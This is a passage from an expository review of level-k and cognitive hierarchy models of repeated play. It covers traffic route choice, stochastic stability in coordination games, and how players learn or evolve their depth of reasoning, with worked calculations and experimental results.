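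For example, at ρ = −6 and α = 0.5, a population of 0-step players has a multiplier of −2.5 and overshoots. An even mix of 0-step and 1-step players has a multiplier of 2.75, so traffic piles up on one road. With equal shares of 0-step, 1-step and 2-step players, the multiplier is −0.75 and the equilibrium is stable. The 1-step players offset the 0-step players, and the 2-step players anticipate both and offset the excess.

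An unbalanced mix of 70% 0-step and 30% 1-step players is also stable here, with a multiplier of 0.65. Balance is no longer a good guide to stability when people adjust quickly. Above an adjustment rate of about 0.6, the stable mixes separate into two regions, and both move towards populations with more 0-step players as ρ becomes more negative. Faster adjustment also leaves fewer stable mixes.

### Steadying traffic with memory instead

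No fixed mix of players keeps the unequal roads stable at every level of noise, because ρ falls without limit as θ rises, and ψ eventually leaves the stable range. The same problem arises without prediction. In *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, Li, Wang and Nie (2023) recall a 2003 result by David Watling and Martin Hazelton that the condition for convergence to a noisy equilibrium becomes stricter as perception errors shrink, and cannot be met in the limit.

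Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having drivers add up past travel costs instead of averaging them. Drivers then make a logit choice based on the totals. If a road is slightly slower every day, its disadvantage grows, so drivers gradually abandon it without reacting sharply on any one day. Li and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the drivers' behaviour, traffic reaches user equilibrium from any starting point, even though choices remain noisy.

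On the unequal roads at θ = 1, if drivers start evenly split, the share on road 1 falls to 26.9%, 25.4% and 25.1% over the next three days. At the equilibrium, both roads cost the same each day, but drivers still choose road 2 three times as often because their running totals include road 1's higher costs from earlier days. By a calculation like those above, this equilibrium is stable for any θ below about 2.67, compared with 1.07 for 0-step players who remember only yesterday. These drivers do not predict anyone's behaviour, but they must keep a running total of costs for every road since they began commuting.

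## Coordination games and long-run behaviour

In a coordination game, people do better when they make the same choice, as when two colleagues pick a file format for sharing work. Such games usually have several equilibria, because everyone using format A can be stable and so can everyone using format B. The main questions are which equilibrium people end up in and whether thinking further ahead changes it. Nax and Newton find that depth of reasoning doesn't affect which outcome dominates when mistakes become very rare, although it can completely change what happens before then.

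### Two people waiting for each other

Ruth and Omar each choose format A or B. Each earns 3 if both use A, 2 if both use B, and 0 if they differ. Ruth currently uses A and Omar uses B.

If both are 0-step players, each expects the other to keep the same format and wants to switch. If both switched at once, they would swap formats and still not match. In Nax and Newton's model, each player has only some probability of being able to revise in a given round, independently of the other, so eventually only one of them revises and they match.

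If both are 1-step players (level 2 in Nax and Newton's numbering), Ruth expects Omar to respond to her current choice by moving to A, so she stays on A. Omar expects Ruth to move to B, so he stays on B. Each repeats this wrong forecast in the next round. Without noise, a 1-step player in this game never changes format, because she always expects the other player to switch to hers. All four combinations are therefore resting points, including the two mismatches.

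The mismatch occurs only if both players are 1-step players. If Ruth is a 0-step player and Omar is a 1-step player, Omar stays on B and Ruth switches to B.

Going one level deeper brings back the simplest behaviour. Nax and Newton's level 3 player believes that the other is a 1-step player, who will stay put, so she matches the other's current choice just as a 0-step player would. The 2-step player of cognitive hierarchy theory is different, because she allows for both kinds of opponent. Let q be the probability she gives to the other being a 0-step player. From a mismatch, she chooses as follows:

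- If q is above 0.6, she stays where she is.
- If q is below 0.4, she moves to the other's format.
- If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, she chooses A wherever she started, so two such players end up together on the better format.

These ranges, and the other figures for this game, are new calculations.

### How noise ends a mismatch

Nax and Newton's players make logit choices based on their forecasts, with a noise level η that equals 1/θ in the earlier notation.

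A 1-step player on A expects to earn 3 by staying and 0 by leaving. When she revises at η = 0.5, she moves to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(3/0.5)) = 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.25%. A 1-step player on B expects 2 from staying, and moves to A with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. Neither probability depends on what the other player is doing, so each player follows a separate two-state chain. In the long run, each is on A for a fraction

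1.80 / (1.80 + 0.25) = 87.9%

of the time. Since the two chains are independent, both players are on A 0.879² = 77.3% of the time.

For two 0-step players who revise one at a time, the long-run probability of each combination is proportional to exp(payoff/η), because both players always earn the same amount. The weights are e⁶ = 403.4 for both on A, e⁴ = 54.6 for both on B, and 1 for each mismatch.

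| Pair, at η = 0.5 | Both on A | Both on B | Mismatched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0-step players | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% | 2.87 |
| One of each | 87.5% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 2.86 |
| Two 1-step players | 77.3% | 1.5% | 21.3% | 2.35 |

In every row, each player uses A 87.9% of the time. Depth changes only how often they use it together. The 1-step players are mismatched about fifty times as often as the 0-step players, because only the 0-step players follow each other. The timing of revisions matters much less. If two 0-step players each revise with probability 1/2 in every round, they sometimes swap formats, but their mismatch rate is still only about 0.8%.

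### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

Lowering the noise makes both kinds of pair spend more of their time on A. In the next table, players again revise one at a time.

| Noise η | 0-step players both on A | 1-step players both on A | 1-step players mismatched | Average length of a 1-step mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1% | 51.2% | 40.7% | 12 rounds |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 77.3% | 21.3% | 98 rounds |
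| 0.25 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 3.5% | about 5,900 rounds |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 0.01% | about 970 million rounds |

A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent in it does not approach zero as the noise shrinks to zero. It is the only stochastically stable state if that share approaches 100%, as it does here for the state in which both players choose A.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, both published in 1993, made rare random mistakes the standard way to choose between equilibria. Kandori and colleagues showed that in symmetric coordination games with two options, such mistakes favour the equilibrium in which everyone chooses the risk-dominant option. An option is risk-dominant if it pays more on average against someone who is equally likely to choose either option. For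 example, if A earns an average of 1.5 against such a person and B earns 1, A is risk-dominant.

To see why, suppose 100 people meet at random to play this game. A is the better choice once more than 40% of them use it, so moving the group from all-B to all-A takes about 40 mistakes, while moving it back takes about 60. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the move back is less likely by a factor of roughly ε²⁰.

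The risk-dominant option may not be the one with the highest payoff. If B instead earns 2 whatever the other player does, while A still earns 3 if they match and 0 otherwise, both players would be better off if both chose A. But B is now risk-dominant, because against someone equally likely to choose either option, B earns 2 and A earns 1.5 on average. Two 1-step players at η = 0.5 would each choose B about 87% of the time. Anticipating the other player does not help them reach the better equilibrium.

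### Why depth does not change the selection

Nax and Newton prove that this selection holds at every depth, starting with 0-step players. Depths can differ between players and vary randomly from round to round, and some players may tend to think deeply at the same time. The theorem also covers games with many players and options, where it uses a stronger condition, Marcin Peski's generalized risk dominance.

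To state the condition, take any two situations in which every player uses A in at least one of the two. For each player, with payoff U, A must satisfy

U(A, first) + U(A, second) ≥ U(best other option, first) + U(best other option, second).

The condition means that any gain from leaving A in one situation is no larger than the loss from leaving it in the other. If Omar plays A in the first situation and B in the second, Ruth's payoffs give 3 + 0 on the left side of the inequality and 0 + 2 on the right. When the condition holds, the state in which everyone plays A is stochastically stable, and when the inequality is strict, it is the only stochastically stable state.

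The proof relies on two biases. One is in people's choices. Mistaken switches to A by players who expect B are more common (1.8% in the example) than mistaken switches to B by players who expect A (0.25%), whether or not the expectation is correct.

The other bias is in the forecasts. If each player chooses A in at least one of two situations, generalized risk dominance ensures that each player's best response is also A in at least one of them. The same holds for the best responses to those responses, and so on. For example, Ruth expects Omar to choose A in one of their two mismatches and B in the other. Both forecasts are wrong, but they don't favour B overall, so her choices are still biased towards A.

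Nax and Newton then let one player revise at a time while the others stay fixed, and show that each of these simpler processes leans towards A. Earlier theorems show that the combined process then also leans towards A, which makes A stochastically stable. The argument does not require players to reach an equilibrium in the short run, so it works for 1-step players who would stay mismatched forever without noise.

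Nax and Newton apply the theorem to people choosing a technology on a network, where some contacts matter more to them than others. The state in which everyone uses the risk-dominant technology is stochastically stable for any network, however deeply each person thinks. The theorem does not apply to the congested roads of earlier sections, where each driver has a reason to leave a road that everyone is using.

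### How long is the long run?

The theorem describes long-run behaviour in the limit of vanishing noise, and the last column of the table shows how long it can take to reach that behaviour. At η = 0.1, two 1-step players who start mismatched stay mismatched for hundreds of millions of rounds on average. Mismatches take up little of the long run only because spells on A last even longer. For two people who play a few hundred rounds, the starting point and the depth of reasoning matter far more than risk dominance.

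0-step players can also get stuck, though on a shared choice instead of a mismatch. If both begin on B at η = 0.1, they will remain there for a similarly long time. More generally, *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) shows that under logit choice without prediction, the time needed to approach the long-run distribution can grow exponentially with the number of players. The distribution is then a poor guide to behaviour, so the paper studies temporary patterns that last for a long time.

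With more noise, play reaches its long-run behaviour sooner, but depth affects that behaviour more. At η = 1, a mismatch between 1-step players lasts only 12 rounds on average, yet they are mismatched 41% of the time, compared with 7% for 0-step players.

### When the theorem gives less, or nothing

The result depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. If all mistakes are equally likely, the theorem guarantees only that A is among the stochastically stable outcomes, and Nax and Newton show that with two players B is also stochastically stable. Depth then matters however rare mistakes become. Two 1-step players are equally likely to leave either format, so each uses A half the time and they are mismatched half the time. Two 0-step players who revise one at a time also use each format half the time, but they are almost never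 mismatched.

People who choose at random also weaken the result. In a 2021 draft, Nax and Newton consider a star-shaped network in which the person at the hub chooses at random and everyone else wants to match the hub. If the others are 0-step players, they follow the hub's changes, and every combination of choices is stochastically stable. If they are 1-step players, they ignore the hub's current choice and try to predict its next one, wrongly assuming that the hub will respond to them. They therefore stay on the risk-dominant option almost all the time, and only the hub's choice varies.

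The theorem also holds for forecasts that don't come from working out best responses, such as expecting everyone to adopt the current majority choice or expecting each person to copy a particular friend. The forecasts only need to have the property used in the proof, which is that if each person uses A in at least one of two situations, each person is also forecast to use A in at least one of them.

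Two of Nax and Newton's examples lack this property. In one, players expect everyone to switch to the least popular option, so if most people use A in each of two situations, players expect nobody to use it in either. In the other, the options are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and players expect everyone to choose the current average. Suppose half the group chooses 0 and half chooses 2, and then they swap. Everyone has chosen 0 once, but players expect everyone to choose 1 both times. A might still be selected in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

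The theorem also doesn't cover a cognitive hierarchy player who responds to a mixture of lower steps, because Nax and Newton's players always have one definite forecast. In Ruth and Omar's game, which is only one example, the mixture does no harm, and for some beliefs it leads both players directly to A.

Attitudes to risk can change the selection where depth cannot. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace a player's expected payoff with

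(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the uncertain payoff. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, and a negative β to bad ones. In the game where B always earns 2, an even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5 to someone with β near zero, but 2 to someone with β of about 0.48. If β is higher than that, A becomes the long-run outcome in a large population with equally likely mistakes. In Ruth and Omar's original game A pays more and its worst case is no worse than B's, so A is stochastically stable whatever the attitude to risk.

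### Clever players who sample the past

Depth can change the long-run outcome in models with a longer memory. In Young's model, each round matches one player from each of two populations, such as tenants and landlords. Each player responds to a random sample of the other side's recent choices, so these are 0-step players who see only part of the history. Saez-Marti and Weibull added 1-step players, whom they called "clever". A clever tenant looks at what tenants have done, predicts how a landlord would respond, and responds to that prediction.

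In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998) model two sides bargaining over a pie. Each side names a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Suppose the sides are tenants, who sample 10% of the record of past demands, and landlords, who sample 30%, and that both value every slice equally. Without clever players, long-run shares are proportional to sample size, so tenants get 25%. Tenants get less because a few unusual demands can dominate their smaller sample, which makes them quick to give in.

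If some tenants are clever, the long-run division is equal. Occasionally, several tenants ask for too much by mistake. Landlords, who have large samples, barely notice, but a clever tenant with a small sample may see many such demands, conclude that landlords are about to give in, and ask for more. This prediction is wrong at first, but if enough clever tenants act on it, high demands fill the landlords' samples and the landlords do give in. Clever landlords gain nothing, because their side already has the larger sample.

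*Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play* (Khan and Peeters, 2012) extends this to any depth of reasoning and to other two-player games. Thinking more than one step ahead has no further effect. If both sides have clever players, the long-run outcome is the same as if the samples were equal in size.

Reasoning further ahead can also leave players worse off. In one of Khan and Peeters' games, players can settle on an outcome where the row side gets 10 and the column side gets 7, or on one where the row side gets 9 and the column side gets 10. Both sides get nothing if their choices don't match. The table shows how many mistakes it takes to move play away from each outcome when row players sample 20 past choices and column players sample 40.

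| | Mistakes needed to leave (10, 7) | Mistakes needed to leave (9, 10) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clever players | 11 | 10 | (10, 7) |
| Some clever row players | 9 | 10 | (9, 10) |

When clever row players see nine mistakes by their own side in a sample of 20, they expect column players to switch, so they switch first. As a result, all row players end up with a payoff of 9 instead of 10.

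The clever players are moving the game to its risk-dominant outcome, so this is not a counterexample to Nax and Newton. When the two sides have different payoffs, the risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger product of what each side would lose by switching alone. The product is 10 × 7 = 70 for the first outcome and 9 × 10 = 90 for the second. Unequal sample sizes among 0-step players caused the departure from risk dominance, and prediction removed it. Nax and Newton similarly observe that long-run differences caused by sample size disappear when players reason more deeply.

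Clever players can change how often people play each strategy even when they don't change the long-run outcome. In *Clever agents in adaptive learning*, Matros (2000) studies general two-player games where some but not all players are clever. Play settles in the same minimal curb set (a smallest set of strategies that contains every best response to itself) as it would without clever players. In a coordination game, this set is a single equilibrium, so nothing changes. In matching pennies, it includes both sides of the coin, and the share of clever players can affect how often people show each side. Khan and Peeters report that when only one side has clever players, those players gain on average, while the simpler players on both sides lose money.

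*Sophisticated play by idiosyncratic agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2003) models the far end of the scale, where players reason without limit. Each time they play, they start from the observed history and reason all the way to an equilibrium, and their payoffs differ slightly from person to person. If players see the whole history, the condition that decides which equilibrium prevails is close to but not identical to risk dominance. If they see only a small enough sample of it, Myatt and Wallace find that they play the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever history they have seen.

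## When people change how far they think ahead

In the mistaken equilibria of earlier sections, people repeat the same wrong forecast every day. For example, some drivers stay on the more expensive road because they expect others to leave it. An obvious objection is that they would notice their mistake. Evans, Gibbs and McGough (2024), in *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, doubt that people could learn the exact mix of those who think fewer steps ahead without realising that others might think as far ahead as they do, especially when play is repeated.

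Drivers who forecast wrongly could see their error in each day's traffic report. But in the model of Shen and colleagues, the share of drivers who think a given number of steps ahead never changes, and neither do drivers' beliefs about one another's sensitivity. If people do learn, they could revise their starting forecast, the number of steps they think ahead, or their beliefs about how far ahead others think.

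### How depth changes an error

Learning is easiest to study when people only have to forecast a number that depends on everyone's forecasts. Let the outcome be

y = A + βf

where f is the average forecast, A is a constant, and β measures how strongly forecasts affect the outcome. In the guessing game, A is 0, β is 2/3, and y is the winning number. In a market for crops, β is negative, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price.

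In equilibrium, the forecast equals the outcome, so y\* = A/(1 − β). Subtracting the equilibrium from both sides of the first equation gives

y − y\* = β(f − y\*).

Suppose the last outcome was above equilibrium by e. A 0-step player expects it to recur, so if everyone is a 0-step player, the next outcome misses the equilibrium by βe. A 1-step player forecasts that outcome, so if everyone is a 1-step player, the average forecast is off by βe and the outcome by β²e. Each further step multiplies the error by β again, so if everyone thinks k steps ahead, the next outcome is off by βᵏ⁺¹e. Like the model of Evans and colleagues, this calculation uses level-k beliefs, not those of a cognitive hierarchy.

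| Everyone's depth | Error multiplier at β = 2/3 | Rounds until under 1% of the error is left | Error multiplier at β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-step | 0.67 | 12 | −2 |
| 1-step | 0.44 | 6 | 4 |
| 2-step | 0.30 | 4 | −8 |
| 3-step | 0.20 | 3 | 16 |

The equilibrium is the same however far ahead players think. When β is between −1 and 1, deeper thinking brings the outcome to equilibrium faster. At β = −2, deeper thinking moves the outcome further from equilibrium. A price that is 1 above equilibrium leads to a price that is 2 below it if everyone is a 0-step player, and 16 above it if everyone is a 3-step player.

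The table also shows that guesses in a repeated guessing game can fall even if people don't think any further ahead. From the average first guess of 36.7 in Nagel's experiment, guesses would fall to an average of 10.9 three rounds later if everyone stayed a 0-step player, and to 3.2 if everyone stayed a 1-step player. To detect a change in depth, we have to count steps from the previous round's average, as Nagel did. Nax and Newton cite experiments by Nagel and by John Duffy and Nagel as evidence that depth tends to rise with experience, while Evans and colleagues cite the same work to show that people are slow to change their depth.

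In a mixed population, the multiplier is the weighted average of the multipliers for each depth. At β = −2, with a share p₁ of 1-step players and the rest 0-step players, it is

−2(1 − p₁) + 4p₁ = 6p₁ − 2.

The price settles if between a sixth and a half of the forecasters are 1-step players. The range is the same for the identical roads at θ = 1, where drivers also overshoot by a factor of 2 if nobody predicts. If exactly a third of the forecasters are 1-step players, the two groups' errors cancel and the price reaches equilibrium in one round.

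In the model so far, a mistaken equilibrium is almost impossible, because an error can repeat exactly only if the multiplier is exactly 1. But real prices can't fall below zero, and this limit makes mistaken equilibria possible again. Let A = 60 and β = −2, so that the equilibrium price is 20, and suppose everyone is a 1-step player. If the price was 0 yesterday, each player expects the others to forecast 0 again, which would make the price 60. So they all forecast 60, and the formula gives 60 − 120 = −60. Since the price can't go below zero, it stays at 0, and they all forecast 60 again the next day.

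### Revising the starting forecast and the depth

Evans and colleagues let people learn in two ways. First, the 0-step forecast a adapts to experience:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + φ(yₜ − aₜ₋₁)

where φ is between 0 and 1. At φ = 1, the forecast is simply the last outcome, and with a smaller φ it is an average that gives recent outcomes more weight. Deeper thinkers build their forecasts on this one.

Second, people change depth. After each round, the model finds the depth whose forecast would have been closest to the outcome, even if nobody used it. Some people at every other depth then switch to it, and more switch from depths whose forecasts had larger errors. Evans and colleagues borrow this rule from the replicator dynamic, an evolutionary model in which successful types become more common.

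In the guessing game, this rule tends to push people to think further ahead. If the last winning number was 60 and everyone is a 0-step player, the next winning number is 40, which is what a 1-step player would have guessed. If everyone then becomes a 1-step player, a 2-step player would have been right, and so on.

At the mistaken price of 0, the same rule leads people to think fewer steps ahead. The 0-step forecast is exactly right there, so 1-step players start to switch to it. A 2-step player would also have forecast 0, but ties go to the lower depth. The price stays at 0 until fewer than half are 1-step players, then starts to rise. If 45% are 1-step players, it goes to 6, then 10.2, then 13.1, and approaches 20.

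Evans and colleagues prove that if β is between −1 and 1, the outcome reaches equilibrium from any start. This holds even if people change only their depth of thinking or only their starting forecast. When only depth changes, people think further and further ahead without limit. When only the starting forecast changes, the outcome converges whatever the mix of depths. If β is above 1, the outcome always moves away from equilibrium.

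Below −1, the result depends on the mix of depths. If depths are fixed and the multiplier for the population is m, the outcome converges when

1 − 2/φ < m < 1.

Averaging over past outcomes reduces the lower limit on m but not the upper one. At β = −2 and φ = 0.2, a population of 0-step players has m = −2, which is above the lower limit of −9, so prices settle. A population of 1-step players has m = 4, which is above the upper limit, so prices do not settle for any φ. A longer memory therefore keeps people from overshooting too far, but it doesn't stop them from over-correcting for an overshoot they wrongly expect. When people also change how far they think ahead, Evans and colleagues find that prices can converge, become unstable, or keep cycling around a level other than the equilibrium.

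### An experiment with announced changes

Evans and colleagues tested the model on 372 people, who forecast prices in 62 computer markets of six. Participants knew the equations that determined the price and earned more for accurate forecasts. Each market ran for 50 rounds, with β at −0.9, −2 or 0.5 and a small random shock each round.

At certain points, the experimenters announced that A would change. In some markets it rose from 60 to 90 in round 20, and fell to 45 in round 45. After many quiet rounds, everyone had seen much the same prices, so the recent price was a natural starting forecast. The announcement then separated people who thought different numbers of steps ahead. This is what they should forecast at β = −2, if the price had settled at 20 when A rose to 90:

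| Depth | Forecast | Price if everyone thought this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0-step | 20 | 50 |
| 1-step | 50 | 0 |
| 2-step | 0 | 90 |
| 3-step | 90 | 0 |
| Equilibrium forecast | 30 | 30 |

A forecast counted as a match if it was within 3 of the 0-step, 1-step, 2-step or 3-step forecast, or of the equilibrium. About 64% of forecasts matched one of these values in the first announcement round, and 66% in the second. In the first round, 24% matched the 1-step forecast, 25% matched the equilibrium, and 3% to 7% matched each of the other three. In the second, the share matching the equilibrium rose to 38% and the share matching the 1-step forecast fell to 14%.

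These labels are less reliable in some markets than in others. At β = −0.9, after the same announcement, the 1-step and 3-step forecasts are only 2.7 apart, so a small error could move someone from one group to the other. Response times offer some independent support for them. In announcement rounds, people who matched the 3-step forecast took about 20 seconds longer than those who matched the 0-step forecast, after allowing for differences between people and rounds.

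Prices behaved as the theory predicts. Evans and colleagues counted a stretch of rounds as converged if the price was within 3 of equilibrium at least 85% of the time. Markets with β = −0.9 and 0.5 converged in rounds 6 to 10 and again soon after the announcements, but markets with β = −2 never did.

People also changed depth in both directions. Some who had thought several steps ahead made large errors when an announcement came, because others had not thought as far. Those who made these errors then reduced their depth. Many of the people who changed depth chose the one that would have been best in the previous round, but other people did not change.

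Evans and colleagues compared the full model with simpler versions to see which kinds of learning mattered. The table gives the average squared difference between simulated and actual prices in the markets with two announcements.

| Model | β = −0.9 | β = −2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price always at equilibrium | 13.2 | 51.8 | 37.2 |
| Starting forecast and depth both change | 6.0 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
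| Only the starting forecast changes, depths fixed | 12.4 | 422.7 | 20.8 |
| Only depth changes | 9.8 | 71.0 | 49.4 |
| Everyone stays a 0-step player | 22.3 | 63.4 | 50.5 |

The full model does best in every column, though part of its advantage over the models in the last three rows is automatic because they are special cases of it. At β = −2, it is not significantly better than assuming the equilibrium price throughout. The version with fixed depths is almost as good as the full model at β = 0.5 but does much worse at β = −2. Route choice is closer to the β = −2 case because drivers also do better by avoiding the crowd. A model with fixed step shares, like that of Shen and colleagues, is therefore riskiest where people react strongly.

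### Learning how far others think

Instead of copying whichever forecast worked best, people could try to work out how far others are thinking. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, let each player keep a running count of the levels that past opponents used. Let Nₖ(t) be the count for level k after round t. The player believes that the next opponent will use level k with probability

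Bₖ(t) = Nₖ(t) / Σₕ Nₕ(t)

and chooses the level that earns the most against that mixture. Before the first round, each player puts a weight w on a single level, and different players start with different levels. A large w means that they hold on to this first guess for longer.

In this model, players choose how far ahead to think rather than being limited by ability. A player may know that some opponents think further ahead than she does, but stay at a low level because most opponents do not. Nobody plays at level 0, which exists only in players' beliefs about others.

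Ho and Su apply the model to the centipede game. Two players take turns either taking 80% of a pot of money, leaving 20% to the other, or passing, which doubles the pot. In the four-stage version, the pot starts at $5. The player who moves last does better by taking $32 than by passing and getting $16. Knowing this, the other player should take at the third stage. Reasoning backward in the same way, which is called backward induction, implies that the first player should take at once, getting $4 and leaving $1. In the experiments that McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1992, few people took at once.

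A level 0 player always passes. A level 1 player takes only at the last stage, a level 2 player takes at either of the last two stages, and so on. Suppose a player at the third stage can take $16. If she passes, she gets $64 if her opponent is at level 0 and passes too, but only $8 if her opponent takes. She should pass as long as

64B₀ + 8(1 − B₀) > 16

which means that B₀, her belief that the opponent is at level 0, must be above 1/7. If she began with weight w on level 0 and has since met n opponents who were not at level 0, B₀ is w/(w + n). It falls below 1/7 once n is greater than 6w.

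With w = 1, that takes about six rounds. She must then stop expecting level 1 players, but by now the weight on levels 0 and 1 has grown to about 7, so this takes another 42 rounds. Each further level takes seven times as long as the one before. Ho and Su prove that everyone eventually takes at the first opportunity, but learning slows so sharply that people may never do so in practice. The speed depends on memory. If players remember only the last round, each level disappears after one round.

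McKelvey and Palfrey's participants played nine or ten times each. For students at Caltech, Ho and Su estimated w at 0.25, which implies that everyone at level 1 moved up after two rounds. The learning model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is better when closer to zero, was −305.8, compared with −312.3 for fixed levels and −357.1 for backward induction. For students at Pasadena City College, the best estimate of w was so high that nobody would have changed level within ten rounds. The learning model fit their choices no better than fixed levels did, so the evidence for learning comes only from the Caltech students.

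Even at Caltech, people's learning didn't fully match the model. The model predicts that from the third round on, no four-stage game would reach the last stage, but 19% did. It also predicts that 27% of games would end at the first stage, but only 8% did.

Ho and Su's published version, *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013), shows that their model can also explain departures from backward induction in two bargaining experiments. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* combines both ideas in this section. In its model, level 0 players adapt to past play, while higher-level players update their beliefs about one another's levels.

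Drivers would find it harder to learn this way. In a two-player game, an opponent's move gives a fair indication of her level, but a traffic report gives only the total number of drivers on each road, and many different mixes of levels could produce the same totals.

### Being right and being smart

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991; published in a journal in 1993), Dale Stahl used an evolutionary model to test whether people who think further ahead eventually replace those who don't. "Dumb" players always use the same strategy. "Smart" players work out what less smart players might do and avoid any strategy that could not be a best response. Types that earn more than average become more common.

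Stahl proved that if overall behaviour settles down, neither the dumb players nor any smart type that was present at the start dies out. Dumb players survive because some of them happen to use the strategy that the smart players choose, and they earn just as much. If the effort of thinking lowers payoffs, the smartest types do worse and disappear. In traffic at user equilibrium, a driver who takes a road out of habit has the same travel time as one who chooses it by predicting everyone else's reactions.

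The weak point of this argument is that people face more than one game. Stahl's answer was that dumb players could have a fixed response to each of several games. But *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Monte, Robalino and Robson, 2012) finds that if new situations keep appearing, those who can reason about others' beliefs and desires have a clear advantage over those who merely adapt.

Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, applied the same approach to the levels of cognitive hierarchy theory, with players who face a game for the first time. Which levels survive depends on the game:

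- In two-option coordination games, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice and earns the same, so only level 0 dies out.
- In two-option games where it pays to do the opposite of the other player, several levels survive together. If everyone were at one level, they would all choose alike, and anyone who did the opposite would earn more. Overall behaviour reaches equilibrium, but many mixes of levels can produce it.
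- In games where it pays to be slightly more cunning than the other player, only the highest levels survive.

The traveller's dilemma is an example of the last kind. Two people each claim a sum of money, and both receive the lower of the two claims, but the person who claimed less also gets a bonus and the other loses a penalty. The best claim is just below the other person's, so each extra step of reasoning helps. But lower levels survive here too if people can recognise opponents at lower levels. Two high-level players undercut each other down to the lowest claim, whereas a high-level player who meets a low-level one only needs to claim slightly less than that player's high claim. In one of Mohlin's examples, the population settles at about 24% level 1, 13% level 2 and 64% level 3.

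Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, extended the argument to repeated play, where players reason from the average of past choices instead of from random ones. Again, lower and higher levels can coexist. So even if experience corrects players' forecasts, it doesn't necessarily make them all think equally far ahead.

### Which mistakes would last

The cases below apply these forms of learning to the mistaken equilibria from earlier sections. The calculations are new unless a source is named.

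In the example with unequal roads, 40% of drivers can be 1-step players who stay on road 1 even though it has the higher travel cost. If they compare forecasts, they find that expecting yesterday's 40% to repeat would have been exactly right. Those who become 0-step players then switch to road 2, and the share on road 1 falls to 25%. Both roads then have the same travel cost and every forecast is correct, so learning stops at user equilibrium.

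Other kinds of learning would also remove this mistake. A 1-step player who sees that nobody left road 1 might lower her estimate of others' sensitivity, and the mistaken state disappears once that estimate is below 0.5. Or she might realise that others are predicting too and become a 2-step player, in which case she would expect road 1 to stay crowded and would leave it.

Ruth and Omar's mismatch over file formats is even easier to end, because only one of them has to notice that the other never switches.

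A mistake is more likely to last if it doesn't hurt the player who makes it. In the even mix of 0-step and 1-step players on the unequal roads at θ = 1, for example, 1-step players who wrongly believe that everyone else chooses at random have slightly lower costs than the 0-step players, whose forecasts are correct.

If drivers copied whoever had the quickest trips, this false belief would spread to everyone. Road 1 would then carry 26.9% of traffic, although every driver would expect 50%. A driver who switched to the correct forecast would increase her average travel time from 1.48 to 1.50. If drivers instead copied whoever had the most accurate forecast, as in the model of Evans and colleagues, the false belief would die out.

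Selection by results can also preserve a mistake that does cost something, if nobody in the population knows better. One of Mohlin's games has these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose C. But with levels 0, 1 and 2, the population can settle with 15/19 of people (79%) at level 0, choosing at random, and everyone else choosing B. Both groups earn 2.11 on average, so neither replaces the other. Someone who knew the true mix would choose C and earn 2.47, but level 2 players ignore others at their own level, so they overestimate how many people choose at random. Mohlin states that any mix with 79% at level 0 is stable, but this is true only if less than about 9% are at level 1, because otherwise the level 2 players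 would switch to C.

Slow learning can also preserve mistakes, as in Ho and Su's model of the centipede game. The players have little reason to regret these mistakes, since passing a few times usually leaves both with more money than taking at once.

Learning may remove a mistake without removing the differences in depth that caused it. On the identical roads, the uneven equilibria disappear once the share of 1-step players falls to half. All forecasts then agree, so nobody has a reason to change further. That leaves traffic at the edge of the stable range, where a small imbalance takes a very long time to fade. If something later raises θ̂, the uneven equilibria return. The price experiment shows how differences in depth can stay hidden. People's forecasts were close together during the quiet rounds at β = −0.9 and 0.5, then spread apart as soon as an announcement gave them something new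 to predict.

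## How well the models fit observed choices

Few studies have tested cognitive hierarchy models of repeated choice on real behaviour. The main test for traffic comes from an online experiment in China, which Ye, Xiao and Yang first reported in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment* (2018). Shen and colleagues later used its data to test their own model. Other games provide much more evidence, but people played most of them only once.

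### Three routes and 268 travellers

In the experiment, 268 people, most of them students at Southwest Jiaotong University, chose one route a day through the messaging app WeChat on 26 separate days. The routes formed a Braess network, in which a road connecting two ordinary routes creates a third. All three took 30 minutes when empty. At user equilibrium, about 89 people would take each route and every trip would last 142 minutes.

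From the second day on, participants could see each morning how long every route had taken the day before. Those who chose the fastest route that day won about one yuan on average, and everyone else won nothing. Participants did not know the formulas for travel time, so they could not have calculated a 1-step player's forecast exactly. They could at most have guessed which route would be crowded.

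Traffic swung widely at first and then less and less. By the 26th day it was close to user equilibrium, and Ye and colleagues ended the experiment.

Shen and colleagues, who number the days from 0 to 25, compared each day's changes in route choice with the previous day's travel times. Until day 16, the slowest route usually lost travellers, as it would in models where travellers don't predict others' choices. But on six of those days (1, 3, 8, 9, 10 and 13), the second-fastest route gained more travellers than the fastest. Shen and colleagues attribute this to 1-step players, who expected a crowd on the fastest route. Day 8 is also when Ye and colleagues saw a mass switch to one route "without explicable reasons".

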